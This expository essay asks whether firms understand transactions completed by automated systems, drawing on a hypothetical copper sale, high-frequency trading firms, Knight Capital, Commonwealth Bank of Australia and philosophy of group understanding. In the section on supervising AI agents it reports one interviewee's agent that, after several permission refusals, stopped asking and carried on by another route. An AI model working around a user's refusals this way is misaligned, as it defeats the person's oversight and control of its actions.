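# Whether an Organisation Understands the Transactions Its Automated Systems Carry Out

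## The question and the notions it needs

Many firms now buy, sell and pay through automated systems, meaning software that completes transactions without a person approving each one. A transaction is an act, such as a sale, a payment or a contract, that changes what people owe or own. Some of this software follows rules an employee wrote, and some runs on a learned model, a program whose decision rule comes from training on data. Either way, the transaction binds the firm, and often no single employee could fully explain why it took place. Philosophers, economists and lawyers disagree about who, if anyone, understands such a transaction. One candidate is the organisation itself, a group whose roles and procedures outlast its members.

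The worry about computer systems that no individual can understand is decades old. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1972) observed that teams built the largest programs over many years and then dispersed, so that decisions came to rest on rules "no one knows explicitly". An essay in Eurozine traces the worry back further, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960 and the novelist Stanisław Lem in 1964.

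### A sale at 02:14

In a hypothetical example, a metals dealer employs Ada, Ben and Chen. Ada devised the rule the dealer's program uses to sell copper. Ben runs the stock records. Chen watches prices and sets the loss limit, which is how far the market price may fall below what the dealer paid before the program has to sell. Under Ada's rule, once the loss per tonne passes this limit, the program sells the highest bidder all the copper that no customer has reserved.

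On Tuesday afternoon a customer cancels an order, and Ben enters 400 tonnes as unreserved. At six o'clock Chen, worried about the market, lowers the limit from $300 a tonne to $200. Prices fall overnight, and at 02:14 copper is $210 a tonne below what the dealer paid. The program sells the 400 tonnes to another firm's program while the staff of both firms are asleep.

By breakfast the copper belongs to the other firm, which owes the dealer money for it. Nobody at the dealer chose this sale. Ada had not heard about the cancelled order or the new limit, Ben never sees the limits, and Chen did not know that there was any unreserved copper to sell. Yet each of them knows something needed to make sense of the sale. If the customer had kept the order, there would have been nothing to sell, and under the old limit the program would have kept the copper.

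In a variant of this case, a learned model replaces Ada's rule and everything else stays the same. Ada chose the past trades used to train the model and checked its results before the dealer started using it. The model takes in the stock figures, the loss limit, the price and a few hundred other quantities, and at 02:14 it sells the same 400 tonnes. With the written rule, Ada, Ben and Chen could together fully explain the sale on Wednesday morning. Now they might pool everything they know and still be unable to say why the program sold at 02:14 rather than half an hour earlier, or why it sold at all.

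### Knowing about the sale and understanding it

When Ben opens the trading log on Wednesday, he sees that a sale went through. If he reads on, he also learns its terms: the quantity, price, buyer and delivery date. He may still have no idea why the dealer sold. A technician on the night shift at a contractor may know how to run the system, pause it and restart it after a fault without ever having heard of this sale. Knowing that a sale happened, knowing its terms, knowing why it was made and knowing how to operate the system are four different things, and loose talk about what "the firm knows" tends to confuse them.

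The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses everyday examples to distinguish knowledge from understanding. A person can know that it is raining by looking, while knowing almost nothing about why it is raining or when it will stop. Knowledge can be isolated like this, as Ben's knowledge of the sale is. The things people understand have connected parts. A car mechanic who understands engines, for example, can make sense of an engine she has never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others.

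Suppose the log also includes a reason, "loss limit reached". Ben can now repeat a true explanation, and it is less clear whether he understands the sale. The philosopher Alison Hills would probably deny that he does. In her example, somebody accepts on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but has only a vague sense of how that reason supports the conclusion. Other philosophers require less for understanding. If a colleague arrives late and says "traffic", the listener seems to understand at once, provided they already have the background to see how traffic explains the delay. On that view, the line in the log might give Chen some understanding of the sale but give Ben none, because he lacks the background.

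Knowing how to run the system is different again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports Gilbert Ryle's 1949 argument that knowing how to do something cannot be defined in terms of knowing facts, or "knowing that". If every intelligent act first required an intelligent act of theorising, he reasoned, nobody could ever get started. Philosophers still dispute how the argument runs and whether it works.

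Philosophers also dispute whether understanding is a kind of know-how, since people who understand a thing can do things with what they know. Sullivan (2018), in *Understanding: Not Know-How*, grants that building explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions are part of understanding why something is so. She denies that this makes understanding a practical skill, because ordinary knowledge already requires abilities of the same kind. For instance, a driver knows that a traffic light is red only if she would have got the colour right had it been green.

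If Sullivan is right, understanding takes little more than knowing, so a good argument that a firm can know things also does much to show that it can understand them. If she is wrong, the dealer might have every relevant fact about the 02:14 sale in its files without understanding the sale at all.

### What understanding takes

From here on, to understand something means to represent it and the reasons for it correctly, and to grasp how they connect. This definition follows the philosopher Kenneth Boyd, who gives three minimal conditions in *Group Understanding*. He takes them to be necessary but leaves open whether they are sufficient.

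The first condition is representation. Whoever understands why the program sold must have some representation of the sale and the reasons for it, which here are the cancelled order, the lowered limit, the fall in price and the rule. Belief is the usual form, though Boyd allows others. The second condition is that the representation must match what happened. If Chen believes that the program sold because a buyer made an unusually good offer, Chen does not understand the sale. Philosophers argue most about the last condition, grasping. A person could believe each of the four reasons and still fail to see that together they led to the sale.

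One popular account explains grasping as the ability to use what one represents. Hills calls this cognitive control and, according to Boyd, holds that it involves some or all of six abilities. In the table below, the thing to be explained is the sale of 400 tonnes at 02:14 under Ada's written rule.

| Ability on Hills's list | What it comes to for the sale |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Chen listens to Ada describe the rule and sees why the lower limit led to a sale |
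| Explain in one's own words | Ada tells an auditor why the copper went, without reading from the log |
| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | Given the rule, the stock, the limit and the price, work out that the program would sell 400 tonnes |
| Draw a similar conclusion from similar reasons | Work out that with only 250 tonnes unreserved it would have sold 250 |
| Given the fact, supply the right explanation | Starting from the bare record of the sale, name the cancelled order, the new limit and the price fall |
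| Given a similar fact, supply its right explanation | Shown a sale of 150 tonnes on another night, find out what set that one off |

The three employees fall short of these conditions in different places. Ada could do nearly everything in the table if somebody gave her the stock figure and the limit, but on the night she lacks the representation, because she does not know that either number has changed. Ben does represent one of the reasons, the cancelled order, but he could not infer a sale from it because he does not know the rule. Chen is in much the same position with the limit. In the learned-model version, Ada loses her advantage. Even with every number that went into the model, she cannot work out what it would do without running it, and running it gives her the answer without the reasons.

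Understanding also comes in degrees. For Boyd, it deepens as a person has more of the reasons or sees more of the connections between them. Weizenbaum made the related point that people always understand a thing at a certain level, in a passage from his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that his grandchild Natalie quotes on a blog. An actuary has probably never studied the foundations of the mathematics she uses, yet nobody concludes that she does not understand insurance. Since nobody understands anything completely, a demand that somebody understand the sale has to be for a level of understanding that fits the purpose, such as enough to explain the sale to the buyer or to predict the next one.

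### Four claims that cannot all be true

With these notions in place the difficulty about the 02:14 sale comes down to four claims, each of which has something going for it.

1. The sale is a meaningful act that somebody must understand.
2. No employee understands it.
3. The software does not understand it.
4. Nothing else could understand it.

Any three of these claims are consistent, but all four together are not, because if claims 2 to 4 are true, nobody has the understanding that claim 1 requires.

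The demand in claim 1 rests on what a sale is. Unlike a change on a price screen, the sale obliges the dealer to hand over 400 tonnes of copper, and it is natural to think that someone must take on such an obligation knowingly. To "understand" the sale can mean to understand what it is, an act that creates duties on both sides, or to understand why it took place. Every employee of a metals dealer knows what a sale is and will recognise this one on hearing of it, but they did not hear of it until eight, and it had bound the dealer since 02:14.

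Claim 2 rests on the point that no single person at the dealer, awake or asleep, had all the reasons for this sale in mind. The fact that the employees were asleep matters less than it seems to, because people still understand arithmetic while they sleep, and Ada still understands her rule.

Some would deny even that this is enough to make the claim true. They would say that Ada knows the core of the matter and, by a sensible standard, understands the sale well enough. On the summative view, a firm understands something only if all or most of its members do. On the fictionalist view, sentences about what a firm understands are useful loose talk about individuals. People who hold either view have a reason to look for the understanding in Ada, Ben and Chen. If they do not find it there, they have to conclude that nobody understood the sale and give up the demand that somebody must. Their views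 are fairly easy to defend in the written-rule version, but much harder in the learned-model version, because there Ada no longer grasps the core.

That version, however, makes it more tempting to say that the software understands. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, counts a system as understanding some property of its target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to the target and supports reliable prediction. A system that has merely memorised its training data does not qualify. Freeborn argues that learned models often qualify, though in a "fractured" way, with competence spread over many locally reliable fragments instead of a few general principles. Ada's three-line rule would hardly pass this test, because it contains no model of the copper market, but the learned model might. Passing would show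 only that it understands how copper prices move, not that it understands that it has sold something and that the dealer must now deliver.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes the other side, at least for the systems behind chatbots. It grants that a system can have functional understanding, meaning that it can put what it has taken in to suitable use in many different tasks. But it denies that language models have human-like understanding, which is based in a body and in experience. Claim 3 is therefore easy to defend if understanding must be human-like, and harder if functional understanding is enough. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, think that the ordinary concept of understanding fits such models badly. They compare a language model to a jury whose members are replaced every morning, with each new panel reading the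 notes left by earlier ones. The jury reaches a verdict, though no juror ever grasped the whole case. On their view, the useful question is whether sound internal mechanisms reliably control a given output, since a person deciding whether to trust the output needs to know that.

The relay jury looks much like the dealer, though Queloz and Beckmann use it for the inside of one machine and set aside the case of many people who make up one agent. Those who reject claim 4 are interested in that case. They hold that the organisation can understand the sale, and that whether its members understand it does not settle the question. Boyd defends a view of this kind. In effect, *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) does too. It defines collective understanding as the capacity of members with complementary understanding to find and combine the expertise they need, argue over disagreements, and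 keep doing so as people come and go. No individual has to understand everything. By that standard, the dealer with the written rule may well understand its sale, so long as Ada, Ben and Chen know whom to ask, but having the answer in a filing cabinet would not be enough.

Economists have begun to describe whole societies in similar terms. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Jackson Hole symposium of central bankers, Brunnermeier (2026) writes that society "understands more than any of its members", because institutions let people rely on experts whose understanding they do not share. He adds that AI agents disrupt this trust. If both claims are right, we cannot take for granted that understanding moves from the individual to the group as systems grow more complex, just when firms would most like to rely on that idea.

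One could also keep claims 2, 3 and 4 and drop the requirement that somebody understand the sale. People sign contracts they have not read, and the contracts bind them. Perhaps the 02:14 sale gets its meaning from the agreement between the two firms, the customs of the metals trade and the law of sale, without anyone having it in mind. Anyone who holds this view still has to explain how the sale differs from a database fault that moves 400 tonnes from the dealer's account to the other firm's at the same minute, since both could leave identical entries in the records.

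## Who knows what inside a firm that trades by machine

At the metals dealer, the knowledge behind the 02:14 sale is split among three people because their jobs happened to be divided that way. Some real trading firms split such knowledge on purpose. In *Organizational Ignorance*, the sociologist Ann-Christina Lange (2016) studied high-frequency trading firms, whose software trades the firm's own money at great speed and earns, on average, two or three cents a contract. One typical strategy relies on US Treasury bonds in New York and the matching futures in Chicago nearly always moving together. Price data normally takes 13 milliseconds to travel between the two cities. A microwave link cuts this to about eight, so a firm that has one can trade in Chicago before slower firms receive the data.

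Lange visited five such firms, for between a few hours and six weeks, and sat with traders at their desks. She also did 82 interviews with traders and with lawyers, compliance officers and technology suppliers who work for the industry. When she asked traders how their systems worked, they kept answering "That I don't know."

At first she suspected the traders of hiding something. Most had fitted filters to their screens so that nobody could read their code from the side. But a lawyer who served these firms told her that the traders might really not know, and one trader agreed when she asked him. He knew in theory what ought to be in the software that ran his trades, but he could not have written the code and would not have understood it if he had looked.

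### How the firms divide the work

A trader, often with a mathematical background, devises a trading strategy and writes it as a formula, which developers turn into code. Another team manages the firm's risk and capital, and sets the price limits and the losses at which the system has to stop.

In what Lange calls the horizontal model, the trader and the developers build the system together, and everyone on the team can read all of the source code. In the vertical model, the developers may work for several traders at once and see only fragments of each strategy. Firms that compete on speed mostly use the vertical model because fast code has to be short and simple, which makes it easy for an employee to download in minutes and take to a rival. A lawyer who had once run such a firm explained that suing afterwards does little good, since theft is hard to prove and the rival is already using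 the code by the time anyone proves it.

So these firms try to make sure that no employee has anything complete to steal. One trader compared building a strategy this way to doing "a jigsaw with no picture in it". He saw this as an advantage, though he granted that it had drawbacks. Other interviewees complained that colleagues could not learn from each other and that the firm did not accumulate knowledge. Firms whose strategies were too complicated to rebuild elsewhere could risk the horizontal model. Some ran both kinds of team side by side, and some gave employees access to more of the code the longer they stayed.

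Managers often knew no more than their staff. According to a partner at one technology supplier, the head of trading sometimes knew which products an algorithm traded but not how it traded them. Managers did know who had worked on which part of the code and when, so that they could find the person responsible if something went wrong. A firm can evidently keep good track of who knows what even when nobody in it understands the whole system.

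Lange concludes that traders partly acted out this ignorance, because not knowing had become part of what it meant to be a high-frequency trader. One trader, who was nervous about colleagues seeing him show her his code, later waited until everyone else had gone home and explained in great detail how he had built his entire system. He added that there was nothing more to it. Lange recorded how traders described themselves and did not test what they knew, so her study cannot show how much of the ignorance was real. The firms also controlled what she saw. To protect her informants, she merged material from several firms into one composite account, and she does not claim that it holds for the industry.

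Even so, her interviews are good evidence that some firms regard an employee who understands everything as a danger and will accept real disadvantages to avoid having one. When no employee of such a firm understands a given trade, this is what its managers intended.

### Pooled knowledge

Even if every fact about a trade is known to someone in the firm, the firm may not understand the trade. Logicians have an exact notion of what such scattered knowledge amounts to, and it starts from what one person knows. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) applies the standard definition to people who supervise machines. A person knows something if it is true in every state of the world that she cannot tell apart from the actual one. For example, a driver whose brake-fluid light is off cannot tell a sound system from one with a slow leak. If the light is reliable,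 she knows only that the fluid has not yet fallen to the critical level.

For groups, the notion needed here is pooled knowledge, which logicians call distributed knowledge. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define it as what someone would know if they knew everything that each member knows. If one member knows that *p* and another knows that *p* implies *q*, the group has pooled knowledge that *q*, even if no member has thought of *q*. *Comparing Knowledge* (2025) puts the same idea in terms of states. A group has pooled knowledge of a claim when the claim is true in every state that no member can rule out.

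The metals dealer is a simple enough example to work this through. Suppose that only three things matter: whether Ada's selling rule is in force, whether the stock of unreserved copper is high or low, and whether the price is high or low (past the loss limit). Suppose also that Chen is awake and watching the price. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. The program sells only in state 1, which is the actual state.

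| State | Selling rule | Stock | Price | Who can rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sale) | In force | High | Low | Nobody |
| 2 | In force | High | High | Chen |
| 3 | In force | Low | Low | Ben |
| 4 | In force | Low | High | Ben, Chen |
| 5 | Not in force | High | Low | Ada |
| 6 | Not in force | High | High | Ada, Chen |
| 7 | Not in force | Low | Low | Ada, Ben |
| 8 | Not in force | Low | High | Ada, Ben, Chen |

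Ada knows only that the rule is in force, which leaves her with states 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ben knows only that the stock is high, so he is left with 1, 2, 5 and 6. Chen knows only that the price is low and is left with 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each of them has four states open, and in three of the four there is no sale, so none of them knows that the copper has gone. To find what they know together, take the states that appear on all three lists:

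{1, 2, 3, 4} ∩ {1, 2, 5, 6} ∩ {1, 3, 5, 7} = {1}

Only state 1 is left. The program sells in state 1, so the three of them have pooled knowledge of the sale. All three are needed, because without Chen, Ada and Ben could not rule out state 2, in which the copper stays in the warehouse.

Nobody at the dealer has to put together what Ada, Ben and Chen know. The three could work in different cities, unaware of each other, and their pooled knowledge would be the same. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) describes it as the knowledge that would emerge if the members could communicate, whether or not they ever do.

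Halpern and Moses rank pooled knowledge as the weakest kind of group knowledge, below somebody in the group knowing a thing, which in turn ranks below everybody knowing it. The strongest kind is common knowledge, where everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. They call the step from pooled knowledge to some member actually knowing "fact discovery". For example, when a network of computers has deadlocked, with each machine waiting for another, the network has pooled knowledge of the deadlock from the start, but no machine knows of it until a detection program has gathered the information held by each machine. A trading firm on the vertical model in effect takes steps to prevent fact discovery among its staff.

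Putting everyone in one room might not be enough either. The definition assumes that people know every logical consequence of what they know, and Moses and Shamo warn that this is far too much to assume of human beings. They cite the remark that a chess player with unlimited powers of reasoning would know the result of a game straight after the first move. The assumption does little harm for Ada's short rule, but a lot if a learned model replaces the rule. If having the model's file on her computer counts as knowing what is in it, then by the definition Ada knows everything the model will ever do. More realistically, she cannot tell whether it will sell at a given stock and price. She then rules out nothing, and Ben and Chen can only narrow the eight states to two, one with a sale and one without, so the three of them lack even pooled knowledge of the sale.

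### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through software it had stopped using nine years earlier. The fullest record of that morning is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013).

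At the time, Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router received customers' orders, broke them into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had relied on a counter to stop it once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router, which left Power Peg with nothing to stop it, and did not retest the function.

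In late July 2012, Knight installed new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. No colleague checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

On the morning of 1 August, between about eight o'clock and the market's opening at half past nine, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight's staff. The emails mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and set off the old code. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades. Knight was left holding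 about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want in 80 companies, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

The facts that would have explained all this were scattered about the firm:

| Fact | Who or what held it that morning |
|---|---|
| The eighth server still had the old code | The server itself; no employee had realised it |
| Something was wrong with Power Peg | 97 emails that nobody acted on |
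| The customers' orders were already complete | Another part of the order system, with no link to pass this on to the router |
| A very large position was building up | Senior staff watching the risk monitor |

The senior staff saw the position build up in an account that collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but their monitor did not display limits, so anyone watching had to know the figure already.

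If only people count as members of the group, Knight did not have pooled knowledge of the cause when the market opened. No employee had realised that the technician had missed a server. Even if the staff had met and told each other everything they knew, they would not have found the cause until somebody looked at the server. For Halpern and Moses, however, the members of a group are usually computers. If Knight's servers count as members, Knight had pooled knowledge of the cause all along. Whether Knight "knew" therefore depends on whether a server, or an unread email, counts as part of the firm.

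Knight's technology staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, presumably because the trouble had started on the day the code went live. Those seven servers then began to run Power Peg as well. The staff knew a good deal about the symptoms but did not understand the fault. Understanding why something happened partly means being able to say what would have happened otherwise, and they were badly wrong about that.

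Knight had a warning of sorts in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether its systems could send other mistaken orders. Its written description of its controls was so incomplete that the employees reviewing them first had to find out what was missing. In the SEC's view, a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the later failure.

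### The Commonwealth Bank's deposit machines

Knight's staff saw within minutes that something was wrong, but an equally small mistake at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia went unnoticed for almost three years.

In May 2012 Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced machines that count cash deposits and credit them to an account at once. Australian law requires banks to report any cash transaction of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the government's financial intelligence agency, within ten business days. The bank automated these reports for the new machines. The bank and AUSTRAC describe how this went wrong in an agreed statement of facts, attached to the bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018).

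The reporting program looked for large deposits that carried one of two transaction codes, 5022 and 4013. The bank tested it at launch, and it worked. Then an error message began appearing on the bank's website after some cash deposits. To get rid of the message, the bank introduced a third code, 5000, in November 2012 for certain deposits. Nobody added 5000 to the reporting program's list of codes.

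From then until September 2015 the program skipped every deposit with the new code. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018), the judge put the number of late reports at 53,506. They covered A$624.7 million and about 95 per cent of the machine deposits that the bank should have reported in those years. Of these deposits, 1,656 had links to money-laundering syndicates under police investigation. The judge found no deliberate intention to break the law. He imposed a penalty of A$700 million for the late reports and the bank's other breaches in the case, such as its failure to assess the risks of the machines.

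The case comes close to the textbook example of pooled knowledge. Whoever introduced code 5000 knew that some cash deposits now carried it, and whoever looked after the reporting program presumably knew that the program searched for two other codes. Together, these facts imply that the bank was failing to report those deposits. The bank very probably had this pooled knowledge in November 2012, but it may not have kept it throughout the period to 2015, since the agreed facts do not identify these employees and some of them may have left or forgotten the details by then. The bank is therefore more like the metals dealer than like Knight, where nobody knew the decisive fact.

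Other employees were examining deposits at the same machines for signs of money laundering. Criminals often split cash into amounts below A$10,000 to avoid the reports, and these analysts' job was to spot this. AUSTRAC's *Amended Statement of Claim* (2017) alleges that by 14 April 2015 the bank had noticed the pattern in 16 accounts, 15 of them under false names, and had reported about A$4.26 million of cash going into them. The bank has admitted more generally that by July 2015 it had evidence of syndicates laundering millions through the machines. The analysts were judging customers' behaviour and had no obvious reason to ask whether a different program had sent its reports. The totals would not have revealed the fault either, because the late reports were only 2.3 per cent of the roughly 2.3 million cash reports the bank filed in the period.

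An outsider, the regulator AUSTRAC, discovered the problem by comparing two sets of documents from Commonwealth Bank of Australia. On 7 August 2015 the bank sent AUSTRAC a report about a suspicious customer that mentioned two large cash deposits. AUSTRAC looked for the matching cash reports, could not find them, and four days later asked the bank why. The bank traced the fault and had filed all the missing reports by 24 September.

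Nobody at the bank had been making that comparison, and the bank accepted that a lack of oversight and assurance had caused the failure. Similarly, one of the controls the SEC found missing at Knight would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A person or program could have made either comparison without understanding the code.

A firm may take a long time to repair a fault after finding it. In a separate case at the same bank, a merger of data from two systems in October 2012 left a field blank for 778,370 accounts, so automatic checks for suspicious activity did not work properly on them. The bank found the error itself in June 2014 but did not restore the checks on every account until October 2015.

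### Supervising AI agents

The programs at Knight and the Commonwealth Bank followed written rules, and an engineer who read the right lines could have explained what they did. AI agents are harder to explain because they choose their own steps towards a goal the user describes in ordinary language. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how people who work in software make sense of the agents they use, which edit files, run commands and often ask for permission first. The researchers interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

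In the survey, 73.0 per cent of respondents rated their understanding of the agents' behaviour as full, 24.3 per cent as partial and 0.9 per cent as none. The interviewees were less confident, and almost half of them described partial understanding or none. Yet 62.6 per cent of the survey respondents had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed to be doing. Since 73.0 and 62.6 add up to well over 100, at least a third of the respondents must have both claimed full understanding and had these doubts.

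Perhaps many of them meant only that they could follow the results. One interviewee reported understanding the output but nothing "under the hood". Most respondents worked backwards from what they could see, with 73.9 per cent reviewing the agent's changes by hand and 67.0 per cent checking its logs or the reasoning it displayed. They were in roughly the same position as Ben when he read the trading log on Wednesday morning.

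The respondents' permission habits matter to anyone who thinks that having a person approve transactions settles whether the organisation understands them. Only 47.7 per cent said that they read permission requests carefully. A third skimmed them, a fifth approved them by default, and a third admitted they had become less careful over time. People did take more care when more was at stake. 76.6 per cent looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 61.7 per cent would never let an agent have sensitive data. But 40.2 per cent sometimes let agents run with little active monitoring. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and reading nothing.

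If the metals dealer made Ada click "allow" before every sale, its system would no longer count as automated in the strict sense. But if she clicked without reading, nobody would understand the sales any better, though someone checking the dealer's files might think that somebody did.

The figures need some caution because the researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online forums and relied on their self-reports, which are probably too favourable. The respondents were writing software, and the study did not look at sales or payments, so it applies to a trading firm only by analogy.

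These practitioners seem worse off than Lange's traders in one respect. A trader who could not read part of the code worked in the same firm as the developer who had written it, even if a partition stood between them. One interviewee, whose main agent handed work to other agents, said "you can't really perceive" what those agents are doing or what instructions they have. Another refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on by a different route. This interviewee could not tell whether the new route stayed within the limits the refusals were meant to set, and had no colleague who had written the missing piece and could be asked about it.

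## Whether a firm understands only through its members

After August 2012 it was natural to say that Knight Capital had not understood its own router. Taken literally, this implies that understanding is a state of mind a company can have or lack. Some philosophers reject the literal reading because they think any truth in the statement is about the people at the company. They disagree about how many of those people must understand something before we can say that the firm does, and about whether saying so is then true or merely useful.

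### Group understanding as a metaphor

The bluntest position is that groups understand things only metaphorically. In *Group Understanding*, Boyd calls this nihilism and argues against it. A nihilist can still say that a laboratory understands a disease, much as people say that the stock market is nervous, but she has to explain why a strictly false sentence is so useful.

Boyd's examples of sentences that attribute understanding to groups include advertising copy about a sunglasses maker's laboratory, which nobody has to take seriously, and a neuroscientist's remark that a working group at the US National Institutes of Health understands how the culture of science enables harassment. He grants that a nihilist could dismiss even the second as shorthand for what individuals understand. He gives more weight to what groups do and how people treat them. A laboratory can explain why a drug works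 as well as report that it does, and people go to groups for explanations and defer to them as experts. We would hardly hesitate to say that a single person who did as much understood. Boyd thinks this is a good reason to investigate group understanding, but not proof that it exists.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* reports an argument from responsibility. People who sue tobacco companies hold them literally responsible, and if a company can be responsible only for what it meant to do, it must literally have intentions. A nihilist, who denies that companies have intentions of their own, can answer that the law may make a company pay for what its managers intended.

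None of this helps much with the sale at 02:14. When a laboratory explains why a drug works, a person speaks or writes the explanation, and a nihilist can say that this person does the understanding. The dealer sold the copper during the night but gave no explanation, and nobody could have consulted it then as an expert on the reason for the sale.

### Counting the members who understand

On the summative view, sentences about what a firm understands can be literally true, because they are shorthand for sentences about most of its members. Kallestrup (2025), in *Knowledge-Qua in Groups*, quotes the classic 1975 statement by the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who wrote that to say the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions is to say that all or most industrial workers are determined to. By the same rule, the metals dealer understands the sale if at least two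 of Ada, Ben and Chen do.

A large organisation may know something that most of its members do not. A university, for example, may know that it is running a deficit when only its senior managers have seen the figures. Kallestrup therefore requires knowledge by a significant number of "operative" members rather than by a majority of all members. Operative members are those with authority to decide for the group, and in some groups one is enough. They must also have the knowledge in their role as members and make it available to the group. Without these conditions, a tennis club would know that the library was short of logic textbooks if its officers all happened to be logic students who knew of the shortage.

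Kallestrup writes about knowledge. If we apply his version of the summative view to understanding, the dealer can understand a sale through Ada alone, provided she has the authority to decide how it sells copper. But he defends only half of that view, the claim that a group knows whatever enough of the right members know. The other half is that a group knows nothing else, and he grants that many of the arguments against it seem compelling. Graf gives another in *Permissive Divergence*, arguing that if the same evidence can make more than one opinion reasonable, rationality will sometimes require a group and its members to hold different opinions. The dealer's case depends on the second half, because the question is whether a firm can understand what none of its members understands.

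### The disagreeing historians

Boyd argues against the half that Kallestrup defends. In his example, two historians of Rome, Celine and Tamika, disagree about why the empire fell. Celine thinks the main cause was invasion by barbarian tribes, and Tamika thinks it was corruption in government. Boyd stipulates that both causes were at work and that either alone would have brought the empire down, so each historian is right about one cause but wrong to call it the main one. Boyd holds that each still understands the fall of Rome to some degree, just as a student can understand a subject better and better while getting parts of it wrong.

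Celine and Tamika can each explain why Rome fell, but they have no explanation that both accept. They cannot agree on what lessons to draw, and anyone who asked them together would probably leave confused. Boyd concludes that both members of this group understand why Rome fell but the group does not.

His conclusion depends on the group having to give a single answer, which a scholarly field does not have to do. Rice (2023), in *Scientific Representation and Understanding*, holds that communities can build up understanding over long periods while their members use conflicting representations. A student who read both historians might well learn more about Rome than she would from either alone. Firms are closer to Boyd's pair, because a buyer who asks the dealer why it sold expects a single answer. The dealer could not give one if Ben insisted that the cancelled order caused the sale and Chen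 insisted that the lower limit did. They would have less reason to disagree than the historians, since the sale required both causes.

### Two ways to count votes

A supporter of the summative view might reply that we should count the beliefs that go into understanding, and not just the people who understand. Boyd's second objection is that we can count these beliefs in two ways, with opposite results. Suppose that to understand P, one has to believe P, Q and R, and believe that P is true because of Q and R. At the dealer, P could be that the program sold the copper, Q that a customer cancelled an order, and R that Chen lowered the limit. Boyd gives the three members of a group the following beliefs, with the vote totals in the last column.

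| Belief | Member A | Member B | Member C | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Q | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| R | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| P because Q | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| P because R | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| P because Q and R | No | No | Yes | 1 |

If we count votes on the whole explanation, only the last row matters. Only one of the three members accepts the explanation, so the group does not. If we count votes on each belief separately, the group accepts P unanimously and accepts Q, R, "P because Q" and "P because R" by two votes to one. It would then seem to accept "P because Q and R" as well, since this only combines what it has already accepted. Boyd adapts the puzzle from Philip Pettit's work on group belief, where it is called the doctrinal paradox.

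The two counts give different results because different people make up the majorities. A and C form the majority for Q, B and C form the majority for R, and only C belongs to both. With a third reason, the gap between the counts could be larger. If each member rejected a different one of the three, every reason would win by two votes to one, though nobody accepted them all.

Boyd finds both ways of counting plausible and thinks that supporters of the summative view need to give a reason for preferring one. They seem to have one, because on their view a group understands only what most of its members understand. Counting reason by reason breaks that rule, since it can credit a group with an explanation that only one member accepts, or none. Counting votes on the whole explanation follows the rule, but it means that a committee could approve every paragraph of its report on the copper sale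 and still not understand, as a committee, why the copper was sold.

The choice makes no difference for the night of the sale. Each reason was known to only one of the three employees, so it would have lost a vote two to one, even though their pooled knowledge included all the reasons.

### Khalifa and Goldberg's fictionalism

A community can be very important to understanding without itself understanding anything. Khalifa and Goldberg (2025) defend this position for science in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?* Scientists depend heavily on each other. Khalifa and Goldberg give the example of a review article in which one paragraph, on how hunger makes animals more aggressive, draws on twelve publications with 67 co-authors. Other philosophers have taken such dependence as a sign that the scientific community itself understands.

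Khalifa and Goldberg distinguish two claims that traditional theories of knowledge accept. Environmental individualism is the claim that social surroundings affect what a person knows or understands only in the way that any other surroundings do, for instance by supplying evidence. Subject individualism is the claim that only individuals can know or understand. Khalifa and Goldberg reject the first claim and keep the second. For example, researchers who study whether hunger makes finches fight have to rule out the breeding season as the cause. A scientist who fails to do so falls short of her field's standard, and a colleague could fairly tell her that she does not understand the effect. The field's standards help determine whether she understands, but any understanding belongs to her and not to the field.

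Their proposal concerns what people should mean when they say that a community understands something, to whatever degree. It should be loose talk for a situation in which at least one member of the community meets two conditions:

- (a) she understands the thing in question, partly because of social factors associated with the community; and
- (b) her understanding has reached others in the way that the community's norms lay down, which in science usually means a peer-reviewed article.

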